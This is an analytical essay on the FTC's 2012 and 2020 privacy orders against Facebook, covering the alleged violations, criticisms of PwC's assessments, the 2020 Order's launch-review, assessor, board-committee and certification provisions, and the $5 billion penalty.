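One allegation is that Facebook removed a privacy warning while it was still sharing friends' data with developers. Around the time of the 2012 Order, Facebook added a warning to the top of its privacy settings page that friends "can always share your information with others, including apps." It removed the warning from the desktop page about four months after the order took effect. Around March 2013, it removed the warning from the mobile page, together with a link to the page where users could opt out. In December 2012,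 it also launched Privacy Shortcuts, which let users restrict posts to friends but did not mention the sharing with apps.

A launch review should catch changes like these. The FTC's original complaint had described the same deception, so a reviewer only had to compare the new pages with the complaint to find the problem. Facebook had a Privacy XFN review by 2015, but the government did not say whether any such team examined the changes in 2012 and 2013. The reviewers may have missed the problem, approved the changes anyway or never seen them.

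Facebook had information about the risk. By August 2013, it had decided to end developers' access to friends' data, because users "should not be able to act as a proxy" for friends who had not chosen the app. That September, it audited a set of apps and found that they had made hundreds of millions of requests for data in 30 days. One app had made more than 450 million, about 33 times its number of monthly users. An employee wrote of being surprised "that we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason."

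Facebook announced in April 2014 that apps would lose access to data about users' friends. It did not tell users that existing apps would keep theirs for another year, a period that included the months when Kogan collected data for Cambridge Analytica. After April 2015, Facebook privately let more than two dozen developers keep access, some of them until June 2018.

The government also alleged that Facebook generally did not screen developers before giving them access, and only required them to agree to its policies. An automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but nobody read the policy to see whether it complied with Facebook's rules. Facebook also gave apps access without checking whether they needed all the data they requested.

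With so little screening in advance, protection depended on punishing developers who broke the rules. The government alleged that Facebook was more lenient with developers who were worth more to it. In 2013, for example, it considered cutting off apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while asking bigger spenders only to confirm that they needed the data. Facebook did not tell PwC that money influenced its enforcement, and none of the assessments mentioned it.

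The fourth count mattered most for the design of future orders. In it, the government alleged that Facebook's privacy program was itself inadequate and therefore violated Part IV, whereas in the Safari case it had sued Google only over false statements. The government relied on the lack of screening and the uneven enforcement, which it could prove from Facebook's own practices and documents without showing harm to any particular user.

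The remaining allegations concerned facial recognition and phone numbers. Facebook had suggested to about 60 million users that facial recognition was off unless they turned it on, when it was on by default for them. It had also targeted advertisements using phone numbers that people provided for account security, which the government charged as a new deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

### Gray's and Hoofnagle's criticisms of the assessments

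A month after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, Gray (2018), a former FTC lawyer, published *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, a detailed critique of the assessments of Google and Facebook. Gray argued that an attestation can become circular, because management asserts that its program is reasonable and the assessor certifies the program based on that assertion. Gray quoted a security expert who compared a similar kind of certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar and sets its height. In the case of the device makers, for example, Facebook lowered its own standard after PwC found that the company barely met it.

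Gray also described a more demanding test. To find out whether a company requires strong passwords, an assessor can read its password policy or try to create an account with a weak password. The privacy equivalent of trying a weak password would be to follow users' data through the company and out to its partners. Gray found no sign in the redacted reports that Google or Facebook had made such a map of its data, and thought it practically impossible to judge compliance without one.

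Gray identified several other gaps. When a company examines all its products together with one set of criteria, the assessment is too general to be useful. The assessors did not appear to check whether the companies kept privacy promises they had made publicly outside their official privacy policies. Both companies used their own checklists instead of the detailed privacy principles that the accounting profession had published. The orders also required only a program "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, which is arguably less than requiring reasonable privacy.

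Chris Hoofnagle of the University of California, Berkeley, had raised similar concerns two years earlier. Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments* reproduces part of his argument. He argued that large platforms are so rich that only fines of at least nine figures would change their behavior, and that consumer agencies generally lack the authority and political will to impose them. The agencies therefore rely on monitoring, which makes the quality of the assessments crucial. Hoofnagle warned that many policymakers wrongly believed these assessments were as rigorous as formal audits. He also asked how Google's redacted 2012 assessment could account for everything the company did with data in 22 pages.

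PwC could reasonably reply that an accountant performing an attestation checks agreed controls and does not promise to investigate the company for wrongdoing. The 2012 Order required the assessor to use procedures "generally accepted in the profession," and attestation is one of them. According to the IAPP, PwC appeared to concede to The New York Times that the company being assessed sets the standard. If Facebook hid the role of money in its enforcement, PwC could hardly have accounted for it in its certification.

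This reply is fair to PwC, but it does not match what the FTC told the public. David Vladeck, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in 2012 that auditors would make sure the companies were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy." The FTC also wrote to a member of the public that the auditor would have to certify that Facebook's controls had adequately protected users' privacy. By 2019, Vladeck told MLex that the FTC would probably write the orders differently.

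A misleading assessment can also protect the company. Maureen Ohlhausen, an FTC commissioner, argued in a 2015 dissent in another case that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. If the same view had been applied to privacy, Facebook's three favorable reports from PwC would have given it a strong defense in 2019. Gray recommended that the FTC state clearly that an assessment does not shield a company from enforcement.

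### The assessor, the standard and the FTC

Alan Butler, a lawyer at EPIC, asked in 2019 whether the redacted pages hid an explanation for Facebook's repeated scandals, or whether the assessment process itself was at fault. The evidence points to separate failures by PwC, and by the FTC in both writing the standard and enforcing the order.

PwC's next report is the best evidence of how well it had been assessing Facebook. In June 2019, PwC told Facebook that it could not complete the assessment for the two years to February 2019, but that if it had, it would have found the privacy controls ineffective. It faulted how Facebook authorized developers and handled privacy incidents, and found that Facebook did not properly vet new products and features, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. PwC thus reached the opposite conclusion from its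 earlier assessments, under the same order, once the FTC and Congress were investigating. The government alleged that Facebook's weak control over developers dated back to 2012, though its practices may have worsened after 2017. PwC could probably have found more in its earlier assessments, for example by comparing the punishments given to a sample of developers who broke the rules. A complaint against Facebook's leaders by the law firm Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy alleges that PwC improperly certified the program from 2013 to 2017.

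The standard made PwC's job easier than it should have been. Facebook chose its own controls and could replace one that had produced a bad result with a weaker one. But it may be unnecessary to abandon attestations altogether. Gray thought a sufficiently detailed attestation would look very much like an audit, and PwC's criticisms in 2013 and 2019 show that the method can expose problems. The FTC could have set the criteria itself, or required Facebook to get its approval before weakening a control. In the 2019 settlement, it instead required assessors to do their own fact-gathering and testing, and not to rely primarily on management's assertions (FTC, 2019).

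The FTC's enforcement failure is harder to excuse, because the agency did not need a better assessment to act. It could demand PwC's supporting documents and require written answers from Facebook within ten days. The FTC received PwC's warning about device makers in 2013, about a year before Kogan agreed to collect data for Cambridge Analytica. The warning did not concern app developers, but if the FTC had asked Facebook to prove that it monitored the outside companies that received its users' data, the agency might have discovered that Facebook barely screened developers either.

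## 2019–2020: The Facebook order's review of every product before launch

Under the 2012 Order, Facebook decided which products to check before launch and what to document. The 2020 Order removed most of that discretion. Part VII.E.2 of the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a documented privacy review of every new or modified product that handles users' information, and a longer written report for launches that pose a material risk. The FTC voted 3–2 for the settlement in July 2019, a federal court approved it on April 23, 2020, and the FTC issued the order four days later. Facebook then had 180 days, until late October, to set up the reviews.

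The order lasts until at least April 2040, but who may enforce or change it is still in dispute. In November 2026, Meta told a federal judge that the court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

### What triggers a review

Facebook must complete a review "prior to implementing each new or modified product, service, or practice" that collects, uses or shares users' information. That information includes names, photos, email addresses, phone numbers, precise locations, birth dates, biometric data and identifiers such as IP addresses. Nearly all features of a social network use at least one of these, so the clause covers almost every launch.

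The order sets no minimum for how much a product must change to count as "modified." Google's teams could skip the Privacy Design Document if a product was not "privacy-impacting," but Facebook has no such exemption for small changes. For example, if the new clause had been in force in 2012, it would very probably have required a review when Facebook removed the warning about apps from its privacy settings page.

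The word "practice" extends the duty to changes that users never see. Facebook would need a review to start using security phone numbers to target advertisements, even if nothing on the screen changed. The clause also has no exception for limited trials. A test on a small group of real users probably counts, because implementing a change triggers the requirement whether or not Facebook announces it.

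The FTC announced that the privacy program would cover WhatsApp and Instagram. This coverage partly closed a gap in the 2012 Order, under which PwC had left independently run affiliates out of its assessments. But the new order defines the company more narrowly for the privacy program than for most of its other parts. The narrower definition names Facebook and WhatsApp and omits the usual words about subsidiaries and affiliates. Facebook could therefore argue that a business it buys and runs as a separate subsidiary does not have to review its own launches.

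### What the reviewers assess and record

Reviewers must assess the risks to the privacy, confidentiality and "integrity" of users' information, and the safeguards against those risks. Integrity means protection from unauthorized destruction, corruption or falsification. Reviewers must also decide whether Facebook is giving users adequate notice and, "if necessary," asking for their consent. Other parts of the order require consent in some cases, such as sharing private information beyond what a user's settings allow, but otherwise Facebook decides when consent is necessary.

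Facebook then has to record a description of the product, the safeguards it is adopting, and the "decision or recommendation" that came out of the review. The order gives three examples of outcomes:

- approved;
- approved on condition that the team adopts safeguards or other recommendations;
- rejected.

The words "or recommendation" weaken the third outcome considerably. If a review ends only in advice, a manager can launch a product that the reviewers wanted to reject. Overruling them would not in itself violate the clause, although a record of both the rejection and the launch would be awkward for Facebook in an investigation. The clause also does not specify who the reviewers are, so they could be senior privacy lawyers or junior members of the team that built the product.

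Facebook has to describe only the products it "ultimately implemented," so it does not have to describe a plan that a team drops after a bad review. This saves paperwork on abandoned ideas, but the launches that a review prevented may be the least documented. Facebook must still list all its privacy decisions every quarter, so a rejection should at least appear there.

### The Privacy Review Statement

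A launch that presents a "material risk" to users' information also needs a Privacy Review Statement. The order never defines "material," but it gives five examples:

- a completely new product, service or practice that has not had a privacy review;
- a material change in what Facebook shares with a company it owns;
- a modified product with a material change in how it collects, uses or shares information;
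- a product directed to minors;
- a product involving health, financial, biometric or similarly sensitive information.

Facebook decides which products belong in this tier, and some of these examples leave it more discretion than others. It could hardly deny that a new health product belongs. It could much more easily dispute whether a change to an existing product is "material", and an app for the general public may not be "directed to minors" even if millions of teenagers use it.

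In the Statement, Facebook has to describe:

1. the types of information it will collect, and how it will use, keep and share them;
2. the notice it gives users, and how they will consent, if they are asked at all;
3. any risks to the privacy, confidentiality or integrity of the information;
4. the existing safeguards against those risks, and whether new ones are needed;
5. any other known safeguards that it did not adopt, and each reason for not adopting them.

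The fifth item is the most demanding because the team must name any safer version of the product it knew about, such as one that collected less information, and explain why it did not build it. This is harder than writing a favorable account of the safeguards it chose. The item covers only "known" alternatives, so a team that never looks for any has none to report. But if an engineer had proposed one in an email, Facebook would struggle to claim later that nobody knew of it.

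Facebook must complete the basic review before launch, but the paragraph on the Statement doesn't say when Facebook must write it. This is a drafting flaw, because Facebook could argue that it may launch first and write the Statement afterwards. The wording suggests that the Statement should come before launch, since it has to cover information that "will be collected" and safeguards that Facebook might still need to add. Repeating the phrase "prior to implementing" in that paragraph would have made the timing clear.

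### The quarterly report

Facebook's compliance officers compile a Quarterly Privacy Review Report for the chief executive and the outside Assessor. The report summarizes the quarter's Statements and discusses in detail the material risks and how Facebook addressed them. One appendix contains the full text of every Statement. Another lists all the privacy decisions from the basic reviews, including those for launches that did not need a Statement.

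The Assessor must receive the appendices at least 21 days before each quarterly meeting of the privacy committee of Facebook's board, and the summary at least 14 days before it. The Assessor can therefore have up to a week with the original Statements before reading the compliance officers' account of them, although Facebook may send everything at once.

The FTC receives a copy of the report only if it asks for one. The same is true of the Department of Justice under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019). Neither order requires Facebook to publish the report or show it to users.

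Wilson (2019), in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, defended the settlement by saying that Facebook would have to document its decisions on privacy risks and send them to both its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its board. She was right about Zuckerberg, but the board's committee does not receive the quarterly report and learns about material risks mainly through briefings from management and meetings with the Assessor.

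### One feature, step by step

Suppose Facebook wants to launch Yearbook, an invented photo tool for users aged 13 to 17, on July 6. Yearbook finds a teenager's face in friends' photos and collects those photos in an album friends can see. To recognize the face, it computes a template, a set of numbers describing the face's features.

In June, the product team explains Yearbook to Facebook's privacy reviewers. The reviewers worry that somebody could steal the face templates, because a teenager can't change their face the way they could change a stolen password. Yearbook also has to scan photos of people who never chose to use it, and an album could reveal which school a teenager attends.

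The reviewers next consider notice and consent. The order's separate rules on facial recognition limit Facebook's discretion here. Before creating a facial recognition template for a user who has the older "Tag Suggestions" setting, Facebook must give a clear notice, separate from the privacy policy, and get the user's express consent. It needs fresh consent to use an existing template in a materially new way. A notice aimed at a particular group, such as children, must be understandable to reasonable members of that group. The rule on new templates may not cover a teenager who joined later and never received the "Tag Suggestions" setting, so the reviewers would have to decide for themselves whether consent is necessary.

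Yearbook is approved on three conditions. Facebook must ask every teenager for consent, keep albums private until their owner shares them, and delete the template when a user turns the tool off.

Yearbook needs a Statement because it is completely new, is directed to minors and uses biometric information. The team finishes the Statement on July 1. Under the fifth item, it reports that Yearbook could have computed the templates on users' phones, so Facebook would not have had to store them. The team rejected this option because the tool would have run too slowly on older phones.

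Yearbook launches on July 6 and the quarter ends on September 30. If the board's committee meets on November 10, the documents travel as follows:

| Document | Author | Readers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the basic review | Facebook staff, whom the order does not specify | None specified, though the decision goes into the quarterly list | Review complete before July 6 |
| Privacy Review Statement | Facebook staff, whom the order does not specify | Chief executive and Assessor, in an appendix to the quarterly report | Written by July 1; to the Assessor by October 20 |
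| List of all privacy decisions | Compliance officers | Chief executive and Assessor | To the Assessor by October 20 |
| Summary of the quarter's Statements | Compliance officers | Chief executive and Assessor | To the Assessor by October 27 |
| Copy of the whole quarterly report | Compliance officers | FTC and Department of Justice | Only on request |

The chief executive may rely on the summary when certifying to the FTC that Facebook is in compliance, and does not have to read the Statement on Yearbook.

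On this timetable, teenagers could use Yearbook for 106 days before Facebook had to show the Statement to anyone outside the company. The Assessor might then ask how many users had older phones, and whether the team had tested the tool on those phones. If the answers were poor, the Assessor could raise the matter with the committee. Yearbook would stay online in the meantime unless Facebook chose to withdraw it.

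The review also covers only risks to information. If Yearbook included a filter that imitated cosmetic surgery, it might make teenagers feel worse about their appearance, but the reviewers could ignore this because it does not concern privacy, confidentiality or integrity. Nearly every US state and territory has since dealt with such filters directly. In August 2026, Meta agreed in a $17 billion settlement to bar users under 18 from them, according to *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections* (Smalley, 2026). Under a ban like that, a reviewer only has to check whether the product contains the filter, and a written justification cannot exempt it.

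### Limits that the order does not set

Part VII.E.2 does not stop Facebook from launching a product, however great the risk. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) applies the clause to Facebook's plan to integrate Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. Facebook would have to describe the risks of combining the services, its plans for reducing them and its method of obtaining consent, "if any." It could then go ahead. Chopra compares this to letting carmakers write down the pros and cons of seatbelts and decide whether to install them.

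Chopra's criticism is largely right, but he underrates the rest of Part VII. The 2012 Order required only a privacy program "reasonably designed" to address risks, whereas the 2020 Order requires one that "protects" users' information. Facebook must also adopt safeguards that control the material risks it identifies, taking into account how sensitive the information is and how likely harm is. A Statement that described a grave risk and no safeguard would therefore be good evidence of a violation. But the order doesn't specify how far a safeguard must reduce a risk, so the FTC would have to argue, product by product, that Facebook had done too little.

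The order doesn't require anyone outside Facebook to approve a launch. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, had wanted an independent panel of experts with authority to review all of Facebook's new products for at least five years. Facebook can also launch a product the same day it approves it. The order requires Facebook to test its safeguards at least once every 12 months, so if the Yearbook team forgot to delete templates, the mistake could go unnoticed for most of a year.

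Wilson argued that the FTC should not use one company's case to set the rules for collecting and selling data, which was a job for Congress. Chopra replied that the FTC could have reopened the 2012 Order itself and added restrictions on data collection. Facebook could have challenged the new terms in court, but the judges would have given the FTC considerable deference.

Wilson's caution makes sense for broad limits on what Facebook may do with data. It does not explain why the order has no waiting period and no rule that managers must obey a rejection, since neither would have decided which uses of data are acceptable. Facebook might have refused to sign such terms, and the FTC would then have had to win them in litigation. Noah Phillips, another commissioner who supported the settlement, told CNN that the deal was better than what the FTC might have achieved in court, according to the law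 firm Kelley Drye (2019).

### Existing practice and written reasons

Some observers thought the clause changed little. Bloomberg's *Facebook’s FTC Deal* pointed out that Facebook had said in May 2018 its privacy team already reviewed all of its products. Many of the settlement's other terms also required things Facebook was already doing or had promised to do. Facebook's shares fell by less than 1% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the order to hold back its business. Kelley Drye called several parts of the settlement exceptional, including the board committee, but rated the safeguards "neutral." In the firm's view, they slowed launches and opened them to deliberation without restricting what Facebook could do.

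However, there is good reason to doubt that Facebook's earlier reviews were equivalent. More than a year after Facebook said that it reviewed every new product, PwC criticized how the company vetted them. Reviewing every product does little good if the reviews are superficial, and the 2012 Order had never specified what a review should contain.

Facebook also presented the order as a major change. In *FTC Agreement Brings Rigorous New Standards for Protecting Your Privacy*, Stretch (2019) promised that the company would document its decisions more thoroughly and model its privacy controls on its financial ones. In *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy*, Protti (2020) wrote that thousands of employees were working on privacy projects by April 2020. Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) lists a dedicated Privacy Review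 function among the company's new teams and processes.

Facebook had an interest in making its reforms sound large, and the number of employees does not show how well they reviewed products. The 2021 announcement is more informative about what was still missing, because in it Facebook acknowledged that the first outside assessment under the order had called for more attention to documentation and consistency. If Facebook's reviews had already met the order's standard in 2018, it should not have had this problem three years later.

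Written reasons can improve a decision because their author has to defend them to someone else. Under the 2020 Order, for example, Facebook would probably have needed a Statement to treat apps more leniently if they bought more advertising, because that would have changed how apps got users' data. The team would have had to explain why it rejected the known alternative of applying the same rule to every app. A manager might well choose the fairer rule rather than sign a document that gave advertising revenue as the reason. Wilson made the related argument that recording decisions and passing them up the company makes senior executives share responsibility for them.

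Staff can also learn to write uninformative reasons. "Technical constraints" could justify rejecting almost any safeguard, and the clause does not require evidence for a stated reason. It does not prohibit commercial reasons either, so a manager willing to put profit ahead of privacy in writing can still launch. The effect on decisions therefore depends on whether the Assessor or the FTC questions the reasons Facebook gives.

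The case for the records as evidence is stronger. Chopra complained that Facebook had struggled to answer many of the FTC's data requests during the 2018 investigation and had resisted handing over documents from Zuckerberg's files. He doubted that the FTC had seen the full range of violations. The statements would have helped with this problem. Facebook has to write them in a fixed format even when it isn't under investigation, and the FTC can request them every quarter. They record which risks and alternatives Facebook knew about, which investigators would otherwise have to reconstruct from emails years later.

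The clause also makes one kind of violation much easier to prove. To show that Facebook's privacy program was inadequate under the 2012 Order, the government had to examine how the company had treated developers over several years. Under the 2020 Order, the FTC can ask Facebook for its review of a product it has launched. If Facebook never did one, it has broken the order, even if the product harmed nobody.

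## 2019–2020: The assessor, the board committee and the chief executive's certification

Under Parts VIII to XI and XV of the 2020 Order, an outside Assessor, a committee of Facebook's board, the chief executive and the FTC check the launch reviews that Facebook's staff carry out. A product can launch without approval from any of them, so they influence launches indirectly, by criticizing past reviews and collecting evidence that the government could use against the company.

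### The Assessor

Facebook still selects and pays the Assessor. Part V of the 2012 Order (reprinted in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*) let a senior FTC official reject the company's choice by giving detailed reasons in writing. The official keeps the power to reject it under the 2020 Order, and the board's new privacy committee must also approve it. The accompanying court order gives the Department of Justice an equal right of approval. The 2020 Order drops the minimum of three years' experience in privacy and requires only a "qualified, objective, independent" professional.

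The 2012 Order had no rule on dismissing an assessor. Under the new order, Facebook needs a majority vote of the privacy committee to do so. The FTC said in its press release that it could also remove the Assessor, but the new order only lets the agency approve the people Facebook names for each Assessment. The FTC could still refuse to approve the same Assessor for the next two-year period.

The biggest change is in what the Assessor must report. The 2012 Order called for a favorable conclusion, because PwC had to certify that Facebook's controls worked. The 2020 Order instead requires the Assessor to judge each part of the privacy program and identify its gaps and weaknesses.

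| Subject | 2012 Order | 2020 Order |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the Assessor | FTC | FTC, Department of Justice and privacy committee |
| Dismissal | No rule | Majority vote of the privacy committee |
| Conclusion | Certifies that the controls work effectively | Judges each part of the program and identifies gaps |
| Management's assertions | No limit on relying on them | No finding may rely primarily on them |
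| Evidence | Facebook keeps the supporting material for three years | Assessor identifies the evidence, explains why it is sufficient and keeps it for five years |
| Delivery to the FTC | First report automatically, later ones on request | Every report, within ten days of completion |

Some of the new terms correct specific failures in PwC's assessments. Facebook must now disclose all material facts to the Assessor. Facebook allegedly hid the role of advertising revenue in its enforcement from PwC, and doing so again with the Assessor would itself violate the order. If Facebook changes a safeguard during an assessment period, the Assessor has to test the new version and explain the basis for it in a separate statement. Facebook may still switch to a weaker control, as it did after PwC's first report, but the FTC should be able to read about the change.

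The rule on management's assertions matters most for the written reasons in a Privacy Review Statement. The Yearbook team, for example, said it rejected a safer design because it was too slow on older phones. To endorse that reason, an Assessor would need evidence such as speed test results, not just a manager's word. But the order only bars relying "primarily" on management's assertions, and it does not require the Assessor to examine every launch.

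Another gap is that Facebook may withhold material from the Assessor if it has a reasonable claim of legal privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. If lawyers lead a launch review, the Assessor might not see the frankest discussion of the risks. The Assessor itself may not withhold documents from the FTC as privileged or as trade secrets.

Chopra objected that the order sets no benchmark for an "effective" program, and that monitors paid by the companies they oversee often lack independence. The first objection applies to only some of the Assessor's work. The Assessor can check whether Facebook finished a review before launch by comparing two dates, but the order provides far less guidance on whether a reviewer should have accepted a particular risk.

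### The privacy committee and Zuckerberg's votes

When the FTC announced the settlement, Mark Zuckerberg was Facebook's chief executive, chairman and controlling shareholder. The order requires a privacy committee of only independent directors, which excludes executives, employees and anyone whose ties to Facebook might compromise their judgment. A separate nominating committee, also of independent directors, decides who qualifies. Although members oversee thousands of technical decisions, the order sets a modest standard for their expertise, requiring them to understand compliance programs and be able to read privacy policies.

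The privacy committee meets at least four times a year. Each quarter, management briefs it on the privacy program, compliance with the order and material risks. The Assessor then reviews its findings with the committee and management, and afterwards meets the directors without management. After each two-year Assessment, this private session must cover any "problems or difficulties with management." Management must also present its plans for fixing the problems the Assessor raised.

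These private sessions improve on the 2012 Order, which gave the Assessor no audience inside the company except the managers under examination, and therefore a reason to soften criticism. The committee also approves the appointment of Facebook's compliance officers, and only a majority of its members can remove them. This gives a compliance officer who objects to a launch some protection against retaliation by the chief executive.

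However, the committee cannot veto a launch or make managers obey a rejection. Chopra noted that it has no specific authority over the privacy program's design, budget or management. The order also leaves the directors' fiduciary duties unchanged, and Chopra pointed out that they owe these duties to shareholders, not users.

To protect the committee's members, Facebook had to amend its corporate charter. Shareholders need two-thirds of the voting power to remove a member for good-faith actions on the committee or on a pretext. The FTC's press release incorrectly described this as a supermajority of the board. Zuckerberg controlled nearly 60% of the votes in 2019, so to reach two-thirds he would have needed roughly another 7 percentage points, or about a sixth of everyone else's votes.

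That protection is limited, because a controlling shareholder rarely needs to remove a director mid-term. Zuckerberg's votes decide who is elected to the board, so he can wait and decline to re-elect a troublesome member. Only the nominating committee can propose candidates to the board, but its members need his votes too. The board can also remove a director from the privacy committee if the nominating committee recommends it, and the two-thirds rule may not apply, because it concerns the removal of directors by shareholders.

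Under the order, independent directors will hear about material risks and can question Zuckerberg. This makes a reckless decision more awkward, but he can still make it. Wilson therefore exaggerated in saying that the order "extinguishes" his ability to decide alone how Facebook handles data.

### What the chief executive certifies

Every quarter, Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must sign a certification to the FTC containing two statements about Part VII, which sets out the privacy program and the launch reviews:

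- Facebook has a privacy program that complies with Part VII "in all material respects";
- Facebook is not aware of any material noncompliance with Part VII that it has not corrected or disclosed to the FTC.

An annual certification contains the same two statements about the whole order. Each certification is due within 45 days of the end of the quarter or by the committee's first meeting about that quarter, whichever comes first. In the Yearbook example, 45 days from September 30 would be November 14, but Zuckerberg would have to sign by November 10, when the committee meets.

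The duty of Facebook's leaders to certify the company's compliance begins with the first full quarter after the order's first anniversary, although Protti wrote in April 2020 that they "will now certify" it. On a literal reading, the first certification covered July to September 2021 and was due that November, more than two years after the FTC announced the settlement.

The order does not define "material" here either. The qualifier sensibly prevents one late form from making the chief executive's statement false. But Facebook could keep missing a few reviews and treat them as immaterial, even though each missed review violates Part VII. The second statement can also omit problems that Facebook has corrected. If Yearbook had launched without a review and the team had reviewed it two weeks later, Facebook could argue that the violation was corrected and need not be mentioned.

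The order also limits what the signers consider. In making the quarterly certification, the chief executive "shall rely, and be entitled to rely, solely" on:

- personal knowledge;
- sub-certifications, which are statements of compliance from knowledgeable staff who run the privacy program;
- the summaries of Privacy Review Statements in the quarterly report;
- material issues in the quarter's incident reports.

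For the annual certification, the chief executive also reviews the written privacy program. Neither list includes the Assessor's findings, although the chief executive has personal knowledge of them after reading them.

Sub-certifications could improve the reviews, because a manager who has to sign a statement that every launch in a department was reviewed has a good reason to check beforehand. But they also let the chief executive rely on the manager's signature without checking anything.

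### How hard a false certification would be to prove

The FTC announced that any false certification would expose the signers to individual civil and criminal penalties. The order doesn't mention these penalties. It requires Facebook to swear under penalty of perjury that it has received the order, but the chief executive does not have to swear to the certifications. The chief executive also signs "on behalf of" Facebook and acts "solely in his official capacity," which would help a defense lawyer argue that the statement was the company's. Federal law punishes unsworn false statements to government agencies, but prosecutors must prove that the person knew the statement was false.

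Suppose an advertising team starts using a new kind of data without a privacy review. The staff who sign the sub-certifications don't know about it, the quarterly summary omits it, and Zuckerberg signs the certification. If the lapse is material, the certification's first statement is false. The FTC could already penalize Facebook for the missing review, so the certification adds little to its case against the company. The case against Zuckerberg would be weak, because he did not know about the lapse and the order entitled him to rely on the sub-certifications and the summary. It would be much stronger if an engineer had emailed him about the missing review. Staff therefore have a reason to put warnings in writing, though executives have an incentive to avoid receiving them.

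Chopra cited older, stricter case law. Officers of a company under an FTC order must take "all reasonable steps" to make the company comply, and courts have refused to put "a premium on ignorance." This duty still applies alongside the certification. But an executive could argue that the order's list of permitted sources shows how much checking the FTC considered reasonable.

Joe Simons, then the FTC's chairman, compared the certification to the one required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, according to Next TV's *FTC's Simons*. Congress passed that law in 2002, after accounting frauds at companies including Enron and WorldCom. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison, and doing so willfully carries up to 20. Chopra replied that those certifications refer to a measurable benchmark,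 because accountants have detailed standards. Privacy has no equivalent standards, so the comparison works best for simple duties, such as completing a review before launch.

Even with accounting standards, it can be hard to convict a chief executive. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to the fraud. Shareholders, who had a lower burden of proof, won a civil judgment of nearly $2.9 billion against him in 2009.

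*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that US companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002. But they more often changed their actual operations to reach profit targets, for example by cutting discretionary spending. The Act introduced many reforms at once, so the study cannot isolate the effect of certification. A privacy certification could similarly lead managers to keep tidier review records while classifying more launches as low-risk.

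### Incident reports and the FTC's own access

Part IX requires Facebook to report an incident when an outside party has obtained or used the data of 500 or more users, or probably has, in violation of Facebook's terms for such parties. The report is due within 30 days after Facebook verifies the incident, which may be long after it first suspects one. Facebook then has to update the report every 30 days until it has finished investigating and fixing the problem. The FTC described a broader duty to the public, saying that Facebook would have to report incidents in which the data of 500 or more users "has been compromised," within 30 days of discovering them.

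The definition fits the misconduct that led to the order. Facebook learned in December 2015 that Kogan had passed personality scores to Cambridge Analytica. Had Part IX been in force then, Facebook would probably have had to tell the FTC by January 2016, more than two years before the agency reopened its investigation.

But many failures of a launch review would not require an incident report. If the Yearbook team forgot to delete teenagers' face templates, Facebook would not have to file one, because no outside party had received the templates. Nor would it have to report a coding error that showed private posts to the wrong users, since those users would not have broken Facebook's terms by looking. It is unclear whether a hacker who steals data is the kind of outside party that the definition covers.

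Part XV partly compensates for this by letting the FTC look for problems itself. Facebook must provide documents, sworn reports or witnesses for depositions within 14 days of a written request. The 2012 Order let the agency require further written reports but did not mention depositions. The FTC may also use the discovery procedures of a federal lawsuit without asking a court first, and interview any employee who agrees. In the Yearbook example, the FTC could demand the speed tests and question the engineers under oath.

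FTC staff may also pose as consumers or suppliers. They could, for example, register an app and see whether Facebook checks why the app needs users' data. This resembles the practical tests that Gray recommended for assessors.

These powers are useful only if the government uses them. The U.S. Department of Justice told the court that Facebook would submit privacy review reports to the government for every new or modified product. This overstated the duty, because Facebook must hand over its quarterly reports only on request.

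### The $5 billion penalty and the 3–2 vote

Simons, Wilson and Noah Phillips voted for the settlement, and Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter dissented. Simons argued that the alternative to the settlement was years of litigation that would probably achieve "far less," Next TV reported. In his view, the agency had little authority over Facebook's privacy practices beyond requiring the company to be truthful about them. Wilson added that the FTC could not legally remove Zuckerberg, and that any remedy had to relate to the violations in the complaint. She described the reviews, certifications and outside assessments as "speed bumps" that would slow Zuckerberg and the company down.

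The court approved the settlement in April 2020. In a statement published by the FTC, Simons welcomed the court's view that the order would provide "substantially more transparency and accountability" for executives' privacy decisions.

MIT Technology Review reported that Slaughter would have preferred to take Facebook to court, and noted that the company's share price rose when news of the fine leaked. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), she was "skeptical" that the order would have a "meaningful disciplining effect" because it did not meaningfully limit how Facebook collected, used and shared data. The majority thought Congress should set such limits, but that does not explain why the board committee and the Assessor have so little power over a company that had allegedly broken its first order for years.

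The penalty was far larger than past penalties. By Simons's figures, it equaled 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. Polonetsky calculated in *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky* (2019) that it was more than twice the maximum fine under the European Union's data protection law. Chopra replied that Facebook's many violations over several years could have brought far larger fines in Europe, and bans on processing data.

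Chopra's main complaint was that the FTC had not compared the penalty with what Facebook gained from the violations. In the Safari case, the agency estimated that Google had earned at most $4 million, and the $22.5 million penalty was more than five times that. At the same ratio, a $5 billion penalty would correspond to gains of about $890 million, or 1.6% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Chopra thought the true gains were probably well above $5 billion. He did not publish a calculation, but the majority cited no estimate either, so it had no good answer to the charge that breaking the order might have been profitable.

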